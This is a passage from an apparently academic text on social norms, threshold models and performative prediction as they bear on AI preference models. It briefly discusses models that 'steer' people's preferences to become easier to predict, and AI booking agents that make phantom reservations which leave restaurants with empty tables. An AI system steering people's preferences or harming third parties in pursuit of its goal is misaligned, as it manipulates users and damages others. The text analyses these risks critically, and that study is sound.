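A norm can even affect people who never follow it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who still recognised duties to share food and repay help. They hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone with a claim on the meat, and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. Fitting a preference model to their choices would have given the false result that they liked repairing roofs in the dark.

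Her test for a norm is to ask whether people would still want to follow the rule if they came to believe that others didn't, or that others didn't expect it of them. People brush their teeth whatever their neighbours do. But someone who expects her co-workers to go by seniority would not even ask for a salary in proportion to her education. A designer can put the same test to each preference in the data by asking about the two changes separately:

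| Recorded choice | If colleagues stopped doing it | If colleagues still did it but no longer expected it | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a contract before signing | Continues | Continues | Habit or personal standard |
| Saving files in the team's usual format | Stops | Continues | Convention |
| Writing thank-you notes by hand | Stops | Stops | Social norm |

When an answer changes, the designer should ask how many others would have to stop following the norm before the respondent did, and what the respondent would do if nobody could find out. The second question helps identify people who follow the norm because they fear what others might do to them. First answers may not be reliable, because people often follow norms automatically. As Bicchieri observes, someone who has always told the truth may not know that he is ready to lie until he has to imagine a world of liars.

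People can also badly misjudge each other's views. In an Oregon study in the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports that people often act on what they think others approve of, regardless of their own views. A survey that asks only for people's own opinions would therefore miss much of what determines their behaviour.

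Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao designed a way to measure these expectations in 2009. They first ask each participant which action is most appropriate, then pay participants for correctly predicting how the others answered. *Measuring norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2024) examines a weakness in this method. The first step doesn't reward honesty, so if people give the respectable answer instead of their real one, the second step pays others for predicting it.

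*Norms in the Wild / Book Review* (2017) raises an objection to Bicchieri's account that affects how a developer should build the model: if John's choice depends on Jane's, he cares about what Jane will do, not about his own belief about what she will do. Rationally, his action should depend on that belief, but his preference should not.

For the thank-you notes, this means scoring each combination of what the worker does and what a colleague does. Suppose a worker gives these invented scores:

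| | Colleague writes by hand | Colleague uses a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Worker writes by hand | 5 | 1 |
| Worker uses a chatbot | 0 | 4 |

If the worker thinks that a share $p$ of colleagues write by hand, handwriting is worth $5p + (1-p)$ and the chatbot is worth $4(1-p)$. The worker therefore prefers handwriting when $p$ is above 0.375. When the worker's estimate drops from 40 to 35 percent, the worker switches from handwriting to the chatbot, although none of the four scores has changed. In this example, the scores represent a fundamental preference, and the choice between pen and chatbot is a conditional one. The developer would learn only the choice from ordinary comparison data.

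### How a small change can end a norm

The worker in this example would give up handwriting once more than 62.5 percent of colleagues had done so. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied what happens when everyone has such a threshold but the thresholds differ. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

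If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds. But anyone who judged them by their behaviour would think the first crowd was made up of radicals and the second of law-abiding citizens and one troublemaker.

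Let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is at or below $x$, and $r_t$ the share who have joined by step $t$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the process stops at the first share where $F(r) = r$. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 percent. As the spread of the curve increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. On his equation, a standard deviation of 12 leaves about 4 people rioting and one of 13 leaves almost nobody out.

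The same arithmetic applies when people abandon a norm, if the thresholds are for giving up the thank-you note. A developer would need very good data to determine which side of the jump an office was on. With a survey of 100 people, the developer could estimate a standard deviation of about 12.5 only to within 1.7 either way, and so could not distinguish the two cases even if everyone knew their own threshold and reported it correctly.

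Pilot studies have a related problem. Granovetter considered a city in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37 percent of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. In another 14 percent, exactly one person has a threshold of zero but nobody has a threshold of 1 percent, so only that person riots. About half of the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot. Similarly, a company that tried out an AI system in two similar offices could see a norm survive in one and disappear in the other by chance.

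Whether people join in also depends on whom they pay attention to. In another of his examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50 percent has not. If this person knows 20 of the people there, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the 48 percent becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, which is enough for this person to join. If a few close-knit teams adopt an AI system, their norms may change long before the change is visible in company-wide figures.

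Real people are less exact than Granovetter's. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran his model with people who sometimes act too early or too late, or drop out again. The chance that a person with threshold $T$ takes part when a share $L$ is already doing so, both in percentage points, is

$$P = \sigma\big(0.2\,(L - T)\big)$$

with the same logistic function $\sigma$ as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone whose threshold is ten points above the current level joins anyway 12 percent of the time.

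Near the critical point, this randomness made the outcome easier to predict. With exact thresholds that had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the others stalled. With the small errors, all of them reached nearly full participation within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten steps, because a larger group has more people who might act out of turn and fill a gap. Groups of ten remained hard to predict.

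In a large population, then, the lack of a person with a threshold of 1 matters less than Granovetter's example suggests, and a developer can learn more from the average threshold. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that groups with too few instigators reliably failed to start a cascade when people followed their thresholds exactly, yet sometimes started one when people made errors. The errors never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. If the same holds for norms, people could abandon a norm that everyone currently follows months after an AI system's release, with no further change in anyone's threshold. Both studies are theoretical, however, and neither measured real people's thresholds.

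### Preferences that people hide

In Granovetter's model, people act on what they want once enough others have acted. The economist Timur Kuran added that until then they may lie about what they want, which he calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how people decide what to say in public by weighing the outcome they privately want against the effect on their reputation and the discomfort of not speaking their mind. When a few people speak up, it becomes safer for others to do so, and a regime or custom that seemed to have wide support can lose it within weeks.

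In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran uses this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe were such a surprise. He cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, which asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them. Many of these people had presumably disliked the government all along but did not know how many others did.

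Social psychologists call that second problem pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe their private views are unusual. Bicchieri gives the example of women who wear a veil that many of them may dislike. Each could take the others' veils as a sign of deep religious conviction, conclude that everyone expects the same of her, and go on wearing hers. Publishing an honest survey might end the misunderstanding, but it would do less for women who know what the others think but fear punishment from people with power over them.

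The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) argues in *Unleashed* that when a norm weakens, some of the preferences that appear had been hidden and others are new. A developer could detect only the hidden ones in advance, since the new ones would not exist yet. To do so, the developer could compare people's anonymous answers with the answers they give in front of others. A large gap would be a warning that the publicly stated preference might not outlast the norm.

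### Whether new rules change beliefs or values

Many more Americans began wearing seat belts after states required them to, although the police rarely caught anyone who didn't. If fear of a fine can't explain such a change, the law may have changed what people believe or what they want.

Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, doubts that "what people want" is a clear enough idea to settle the matter. He describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. Over a third of the drivers dropped the flyer on the ground, but almost none did so among those who had just seen a stranger pick up a fast-food bag and throw it in a bin. Sunstein finds it unhelpful to say that these drivers had a stronger preference for using bins, since that leaves out the reason for the difference.

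Roles have a similar effect. Sunstein invents a Californian, John Jones, who finds recycling irritating and doesn't do it, yet supports a law that would force him to. Jones chooses differently as a consumer than as a citizen. He also buys a Volvo for its safety but cycles through heavy traffic for fun, so it is hard to say how much he would pay to avoid a given risk of death. Sunstein concludes that for many purposes scholars should stop talking about preferences altogether.

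If he is right, a preference model that gives each option one score is trying to measure something that does not exist. A developer would have to record the role and the setting along with each choice, and expect no score to carry over from one to another. But his own analysis leaves room for a less drastic answer. He divides the value of an option into its intrinsic value, its effect on the person's reputation and its effect on how they see themselves:

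$$\text{value of an option} = v + \text{reputation}(N) + \text{self-image}(N)$$

Norms, written $N$, can change the last two terms without changing $v$. A developer who observed the same choice under several different norms could therefore estimate how much the norms contributed to it. Sunstein thinks it is hopeless to take the shortcut of asking what people would want if there were no norms, because even what counts as rational for a judge or a parent depends on the norms of the role.

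In *Law and Preferences*, Oren Bar-Gill and Chaim Fershtman (2004) argue that legal rules change people's preferences. In their model, some of the people trading in a market care about fairness. The law affects who does well, and preferences spread by imitation and learning, so the law also affects which preferences become common. They find that stronger remedies for breach of contract may make people care less about fairness.

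A hypothetical market shows one way this could happen. Good work costs a seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer, while skimped work costs $10 and is worth $20. The price is $70 either way, and a seller who skimps has to pay damages. Fair sellers never skimp, and buyers can tell who is fair. Being fair costs $5 per sale because fair sellers also give refunds that the law doesn't require.

| | Damages of $20 | Damages of $60 |
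|---|---|---|
| What a selfish seller would do | Skimp | Good work |
| What a buyer would gain by choosing a selfish seller | −$30, so no sale | $30 |
| Selfish seller's profit | $0 | $30 |
| Fair seller's profit | $25 | $25 |

With low damages, buyers avoid selfish sellers, and newcomers who copy the most successful sellers learn to be fair. With high damages, the threat of a lawsuit makes every seller do good work, so buyers have no reason to avoid the selfish ones. Selfish sellers then earn $5 more, and fairness gradually dies out. Sales records would show good work for $70 under both rules. The difference would appear only if damages later fell again, when few fair sellers were left.

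An AI system that checked every finished job on a freelance platform might have the same effect as the higher damages. Employers would no longer need to look for conscientious coders, and coders would gain less from being conscientious. The work might stay just as good as long as the checker was running.

In *Does the Law Change Preferences?*, the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser (2021) deny that such effects are changes in preference. They define a preference as a ranking based on what a person cares about, such as money, safety or the welfare of others, and how the person combines those concerns. A law changes preferences only if it changes the concerns or how people combine them. Someone who refuses to eat highly intelligent animals may give up octopus after reading about how clever octopuses are, but she still cares about the same things.

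Arlen and Kornhauser analyse new laws in the same way. Suppose a country bans bribery, and the ban convinces two businesswomen, Hui and Janice, that bribery is harmful and wrong. Both are certain they would never be caught. Hui cares about not harming others, so she stops paying bribes. Janice cares only about her money and her career, so she carries on. The law gave both women the same new belief, but it changed only Hui's behaviour because only she already had a reason to act on that belief. Arlen and Kornhauser review the main ways scholars have said laws shape preferences, and conclude that each works by changing either what people believe about their options or the consequences they face.

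They reply to Bar-Gill and Fershtman that no individual changes in that model, where fair people prosper and selfish people do not. They also object to the assumption that everyone can see who is fair. Without that assumption, a selfish seller could imitate a fair one whenever a customer might notice. In the invented market above, such imitation would remove the fair sellers' advantage under low damages.

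The point about imitation is good, but the rest of the reply does not help developers of preference models. They usually fit a model to a population, and a population's choices can change without anyone changing their mind, as in Bowles's model of traits that spread by copying. Arlen and Kornhauser could be right about every person while Bar-Gill and Fershtman are right about the market as a whole.

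A more general problem with the argument about beliefs is that it succeeds partly by definition. If Hui's concerns include "following the norms of my society", then any new norm counts as a new fact about her options, and almost nothing short of a change of character would count as a change in preferences. Arlen and Kornhauser acknowledge that what an economist treats as fundamental depends on the choice being studied. They also examine theories rather than data, so they show only that beliefs could explain the effects of new laws.

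They limit their conclusion to the short run. Laws against discrimination in schools and housing, if the state enforces them, could lead children to make friends of other races and grow up without their parents' prejudices. Bowles described this slow process, which depends on the law having changed daily life.

The two positions call for different repairs to a preference model. If only beliefs have changed, the developer can update them and keep the rest, as with the four scores for the thank-you notes. If more than beliefs has changed, the developer has to sample the population again, and should compare newcomers with people who were there before. Janice suggests a way to find out which has happened. The developer could look at people who previously gave a consideration no weight, in situations where nobody would learn what they did. If they begin to act on it in those situations, a change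 of belief is a poor explanation.

### How far a ruling moves expectations

American courts have argued about this kind of loop for decades. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), whether police have conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment has depended largely on whether they intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Judges and scholars have often called the test circular because people's expectations depend partly on what the law allows. If courts permitted more surveillance, people would come to expect less privacy, and courts could then permit still more.

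To test whether expectations behave like this, Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz surveyed Americans before and after *Riley v. California* for *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). In that 2014 case, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision was surprising and widely reported. Immediately afterwards, expectations of phone privacy rose slightly, but only among the roughly 40 percent of people who had heard of the ruling. The effect had disappeared a year later and was still absent after two years.

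This is good evidence that an announcement alone does little to change people's expectations, even when it comes from the country's highest court. It fits Arlen and Kornhauser's view that a law has to be enforced, and seen to be enforced, before it can establish a norm. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most people are never arrested and so had no daily reminder of *Riley*, whereas someone whose colleagues all use a chatbot sees it used every day. The ruling also gave people more privacy, and expectations might respond differently to a loss of privacy. For developers, the timing of a survey matters, because one taken in the week after *Riley* would have found a change that did not last.

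### The social penalty for using AI at work

Norms about using AI are forming in workplaces, and researchers have started to measure them. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). People who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to find them lazier and less competent than if they had used a different kind of software, and they were less willing to tell their manager about it. Participants who read about employees getting help from AI did rate them as lazier and less competent than employees who got the same help from elsewhere.

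The penalty also appears among people who work with technology all day. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average. Engineers who had not taken up AI themselves were the harshest.

People change their behaviour to avoid being judged for relying on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the economist David Almog hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often when their evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, and their work became less accurate. A preference model fitted to their choices under observation would have underestimated how much help they chose in private.

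It is less clear whether the penalty shrinks as AI use becomes common. In a hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, managers who didn't use AI preferred candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently preferred candidates who did. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. But comparing users with non-users doesn't show that use reduces the penalty, because people who think AI is for the lazy are unlikely to take it up. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same workplaces as AI spreads through them. The earlier finding that recruiters came to value human-written letters more suggests that the penalty could grow instead. Wider use may make AI help respectable for some tasks and unaided work more admirable in others.

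If use does reduce the penalty, thresholds follow directly. Suppose that being known to use AI costs a worker $100 a month in lost esteem when no colleagues use it, and that the cost falls in proportion as more of them do. A worker who gains $g$ dollars a month from the tool will use it openly once the share of colleagues doing so, $r$, satisfies

$$g > 100(1 - r), \quad \text{or} \quad r > 1 - \frac{g}{100}$$

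A gain of $75 gives a threshold of 25 percent. If gains follow a bell curve with a mean of $75 and a standard deviation of $12, then under Granovetter's equation open use stops at about 4 percent of the staff. Suppose an update makes the AI slightly better and raises everyone's gain by one dollar. The average threshold falls from 25 to 24 percent, open use no longer stops at 4 percent, and nearly everyone ends up using AI openly. The dollar figures are invented, and a real office would be less exact, but the norm can disappear without a campaign to change attitudes. A preference model fitted before the update would have predicted that hardly anyone at the company wanted to use AI openly.

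## Modelling the loop between a preference model and the people it describes

A developer who expects people to respond to an AI system could try to build their response into the preference model. This looks circular, since the response depends on what the model predicts and the right prediction depends on the response. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a similar circle made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

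### Forecasts that come true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon separately studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani called a forecast private if it has no effect on events and public if it can change them. A preference model becomes public in this sense once it steers a widely used AI system, even if nobody outside the company sees its scores.

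Let $\hat{y}$ be a forecast between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let $R(\hat{y})$ be the outcome that follows when people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if $R(\hat{y}) = \hat{y}$. Now consider the gap $R(\hat{y}) - \hat{y}$. When the forecast is 0, the gap cannot be negative, because no outcome is below 0. When the forecast is 1, the gap cannot be positive, because no outcome is above 1. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then the gap has to pass through zero somewhere between the two ends. A forecast at that point comes true even though everyone has seen it and reacted. (For several quantities at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

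The argument shows that such a forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so might never find the right one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

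Palacio-Vera also distinguishes two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors who join a bank run. With enough hermits, $R$ slopes downwards and a forecast tends to defeat itself. With enough trackers, $R$ slopes upwards and a forecast helps bring about what it predicts. Preferences can respond to an AI system in either way.

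### What happens when developers retrain

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Their central device is the response map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the data that people would produce if the developer deployed model $\theta$. For a preference model, these are the choices people would make once an AI trained on the model was in use. If $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on data $\mathcal{D}$, a developer could aim for either of two models:

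$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A performatively stable model remains the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so a developer who collects fresh choices and refits the model gets the same one back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own deployment would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a developer can check stability with data from one deployment, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every other model too.

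When data change, developers usually retrain. In the simplest version, they fit each new model to the choices people made under the last one:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_k))$$

In a simple example, a model predicts the share $t$ of employers who prefer tailored cover letters, and an AI assistant tailors that share of applicants' letters. The more letters it tailors, the less employers learn from tailoring, so the true share who prefer it becomes $0.8 - 0.5t$. Before release, the assistant tailors no letters, and the developer records a share of 80 percent. After release, it tailors 80 percent of letters, which lowers the true share to 40 percent. Retraining the model on that figure reduces tailoring to 40 percent of letters, which raises the true share to 60 percent. The next round lowers it to 50 percent, and over further rounds the predicted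 and true shares settle near 53 percent, where $0.8 - 0.5t = t$.

The founders' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining always settles like this. It involves three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly people respond: if two models differ by $d$, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. (The theorem measures the difference between data sets by the Wasserstein distance, which for yes-or-no answers is simply the difference between the two shares of yes.) The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for every unit by which the model changes. It must also be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $L$ for every unit of change in the data. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

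$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so at any point the slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most $L\varepsilon d$. Since each slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the lowest points of the curves, which are the next two models, are at most $L\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$, and if that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. Retraining does not change a stable model, so any other model must approach it.

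With squared error, the loss for each employer is $(t-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the employer prefers tailored letters and 0 otherwise. Its slope is $2(t-y)$, so $\gamma$ and $L$ are both 2 and the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. The line $0.8 - 0.5t$ has a sensitivity of 0.5, and each retraining halves the distance to the stable prediction.

If employers react more strongly, so that the true share becomes $1.1 - 1.2t$, limited to the range 0 to 1, a correct prediction still exists at 50 percent, as the 1954 argument guarantees. But a developer who starts at 60 percent next predicts 38, 64, 33 and then 71 percent, and from the ninth retraining on, the predictions alternate between 0 and 100 percent. Every model in the sequence fits the latest data perfectly but is badly wrong once released.

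A more cautious developer could move the model's predictions only halfway towards the new data each time. The predictions would then go from 60 to 49 to 50.1 percent and change little after that. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis does not cover such strong responses, and looks for methods that reach stability with few deployments. The number of deployments matters a great deal for preference models because customs may take months to adjust after each one.

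### What makes the loop unstable

Developers partly determine the sensitivity themselves, through the penalty $\beta$ that keeps an assistant close to its earlier version. Recall the assistant that tailored 20 percent of its letters before the last stage of training, and suppose that it writes every letter on the platform. If $p$ is the share it tailors afterwards and $g$ is the fitted score gap in favour of tailoring, then

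$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{g}{\beta} - \ln 4$$

Suppose also that the true gap among employers is $\ln 3 - 2p$, so that 75 percent prefer a tailored letter when nobody tailors and 29 percent do when everybody does. With $\beta = 1$, the share of letters that are tailored goes to 43, 24, 32 and then 28 percent over successive rounds of retraining, and settles near 29. With the same employers but $\beta = 0.25$, the share swings between about 95 percent and 1 percent for as long as the developer keeps retraining, because the weaker penalty makes the assistant react more sharply to any change in the scores and overshoot every time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also connects the retraining of language models to the theory of performative stability.

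Other companies also add to the sensitivity. Suppose two assistants on the same platform make predictions $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the true share is $1.1 - 0.6t_1 - 0.6t_2$. If one company retrains while the other leaves its model alone, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the predictions settle. If both start from the same prediction and retrain together, the formula becomes $1.1 - 1.2t$ again and both predictions swing ever wider. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) gives a general condition for several models that retrain at once. If a single number that sums up their combined feedback is below 1, they converge to one stable equilibrium from any starting point. A company that studied only its own loop could therefore wrongly conclude that the loop is safe.

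The condition also fails when people's response jumps. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), jumps commonly arise when someone acts on a prediction only above a certain threshold. For example, an email app might show message summaries if its model predicts that more than half of users want them. Suppose 70 percent want summaries when the app shows none, but only 30 percent do once summaries clutter the screen. A model fitted to the first figure turns summaries on, and refitting it to the second turns them off again. No single prediction comes true, because a prediction of 50 percent or less leads to 70 percent and anything higher leads to 30 percent.

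A steep upward response causes a different problem. Suppose people in an office prefer whatever kind of thank-you note is usual. If a model predicts that a share $t$ prefer a chatbot's notes, let the share who then prefer them be $R(t) = 2t - 0.5$, but never below 10 percent or above 90. A developer who starts with a prediction of 45 percent and updates it to match each result gets 40, then 30, then 10, and stays there. One who starts at 55 gets 60, then 70, then 90. Moving only halfway to the new result each time would slow the drift without changing where it ends. Both final models are stable and accurate, and which one a developer reaches depends on a ten-point difference in the starting prediction. A prediction matches the resulting preferences when $R(t) = t$, an equation with the same form as Granovetter's condition for when a crowd stops growing.

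All these examples also share an assumption that may not suit preferences. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the basic framework has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. That is reasonable for an employer who would trust cover letters again as soon as the assistant disappeared, but not for the parents in Haifa, who kept arriving late after the fines ended. Researchers have developed versions with memory, but a developer who uses the basic one assumes that the AI changes what people choose without having any lasting effect on them.

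### Learning preferences and steering them

A developer can reduce a model's errors by fitting people better. The other way is to change people so that they become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering, and separate them with an identity. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is a possible replacement, the loss of $\theta$ after its release is

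$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

A simple example is a news app that predicts the share $t$ of readers who prefer video to text, and uses video for that share of its stories. Readers get used to what they see, so the true share becomes $0.2 + 0.5t$. The stable prediction is 40 percent, because predicting 40 percent makes the true share 40 percent. The table compares this prediction with the false prediction that nobody prefers video.

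| | $t = 0.4$ | $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who prefer video once this model is in use | 40% | 20% |
| Expected squared error on readers used to $t = 0.4$ | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Expected squared error on the model's own readers | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The second model looks much worse on current data. It does better after release, because only 20 percent of readers want video once the app has none, and people who mostly agree are easier to predict than people who are nearly evenly divided. In the identity, the learning term is 0.40 and the steering term is −0.20. For this response map, the expected squared error after release is $0.2 + 0.1t$, so the optimal model is $t = 0$, even though it is wrong about one reader in five.

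Ordinary retraining does not optimise for such gains, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. But a company could still steer readers without intending to. If it released the two versions in separate cities, waited for habits to form and kept the one with fewer errors, it would keep the version that had made its readers more alike, even though the other would have done better in a test on existing data.

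The gap between the two targets is sometimes smaller. When the share of employers was $0.8 - 0.5t$, the stable prediction was 53.3 percent and the optimal one was 52.5 percent, with almost the same error. The news app has more to gain from steering because its readers move towards whatever it predicts.

Neither target measures whether people are better off. The table doesn't show whether readers benefit from preferring text, and the app would be just as stable at 40 percent if video were bad for them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a clearer example from medicine, contrasting two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow them up. If the follow-up keeps a patient out of hospital, the prediction turns out wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving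 treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction correct. A hospital that compared the models only on accuracy would therefore favour the second, even though it is more dangerous.

For the same reason, a stable preference model passes the prediction test but can still fail the decision test. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected while the model is in use never contradict it. In the news app, 40 percent of readers prefer video, but only 20 percent would if the app used no preference model, so half of those who prefer video do so because of the model. Such a model is self-confirming, meaning that it matches people's preferences partly because its use shaped them.

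### Predictions that are accurate and useless

Predictions can oscillate forever under repeated retraining, and if people's response to them is discontinuous, there may be no single correct prediction. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that even in that case a forecaster can always efficiently make predictions that match outcomes.

His standard of accuracy is also stricter than the one from 1954. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon required only that predictions match outcomes overall. If 60 percent of young users and 20 percent of equally numerous older users want a feature, predicting 40 percent for everyone would pass. Perdomo asks for multicalibration, which requires predictions to match outcomes within many groups of people, and among people who receive different predictions. Formally, for every test $c$ in a chosen collection,

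$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ describes the person, $p$ is the prediction, $y$ is the outcome that follows it, and $\epsilon$ is a small permitted error. A test that equals 1 for older users and 0 for everyone else would expose the uniform prediction of 40 percent.

To meet this standard, the forecaster makes predictions for one person at a time and observes each outcome. One algorithm that Perdomo uses adds up its past errors on similar people who received similar predictions. It then picks the new prediction at which those errors cancel out, or 0 or 1 if they never do. At the end, the forecaster keeps all the prediction rules it used and picks one at random for each new person. Observing four times as many people roughly halves the remaining error.

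The random choice deals with jumps. In the email app, the developer could predict just under 50 percent for a random half of the users and just over 50 percent for the rest. The first group would see no summaries, and 70 percent of them would want some. The second group would get summaries, and 30 percent of them would want them. On average, half of the users would want summaries, as predicted. However, this works only for tests that treat nearly equal predictions nearly alike. A test that separated predictions of 49.9 percent from predictions of 50.1 percent would show that both groups' predictions were off by about 20 points.

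Perdomo's own example shows that such accuracy can be of little use. In it, the chance of an outcome is one percentage point higher than the prediction if the prediction is 50 percent or less, and one point lower if it is more. A forecaster who mixes predictions at and just above 50 percent is accurate on average, and passes every test of this smooth kind to within any margin, however small. But the expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for predicting 50 percent for a fair coin toss. If the forecaster had predicted 0 percent for everyone, only 1 percent of people would have had the outcome, and the error would have been 0.01. Predicting 100 percent would have given the same error, because 99 percent would have had the outcome. The accurate forecast has the largest possible squared error in this example because it keeps people as unpredictable as they can be.

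Perdomo concludes that good prediction requires steering as well as accuracy. That conclusion would need some care if the outcome were a preference, because a model that predicted 0 or 1 would achieve its tiny error by making nearly everybody want the same thing. The calculation would give no reason to favour one direction over the other. Perdomo does allow a developer to choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome instead of accuracy, but the developer would then have to decide what people ought to prefer before fitting a model of what they do prefer.

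### Systems that wear out the patterns they use

A system can also lose its value when other people respond to it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when competing AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though each system does what its designers asked. Trivedi and colleagues call such design solipsistic because it treats the world as something that does not react.

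Their central claim is that optimising a system on past regularities can be self-undermining. The harder it exploits a pattern in the old data, the stronger other people's reasons to change the behaviour behind that pattern. This resembles the Lucas critique, with the added claim that better optimisation makes the problem worse. If $J_{\text{train}}$ is the system's performance on historical data and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ its performance once others have adapted, a system with adjustable parameters $\theta$ is self-undermining when

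$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

so that the change which most improves the first makes the second worse.

Cover letters give a simple case. Say that tailoring a letter was worth 10 dollars to an applicant in the old data, and that this value falls by 12 cents for each percentage point of letters that the assistant tailors. If it tailors a share $\theta$, the historical estimate of the average gain per letter is $10\theta$ dollars, while the real gain is

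$$\theta(10 - 12\theta) = 10\theta - 12\theta^2$$

Tailoring more letters raises both the historical estimate and applicants' financial gain until about 42 percent of letters are tailored. Beyond that, more tailoring still raises the estimate but leaves applicants with less money, and above 83 percent they would be better off with an assistant that never tailored letters. An assistant chosen by the estimate alone would tailor every letter.

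Trivedi and colleagues prove that a system is self-undermining if others respond smoothly in their own best interests, those responses hurt the system, and they are strong enough to outweigh the direct benefit. The proof is sound, but the last two conditions come close to assuming the conclusion. Whether they hold for a particular AI system depends on its users and competitors, and cannot be proved in general.

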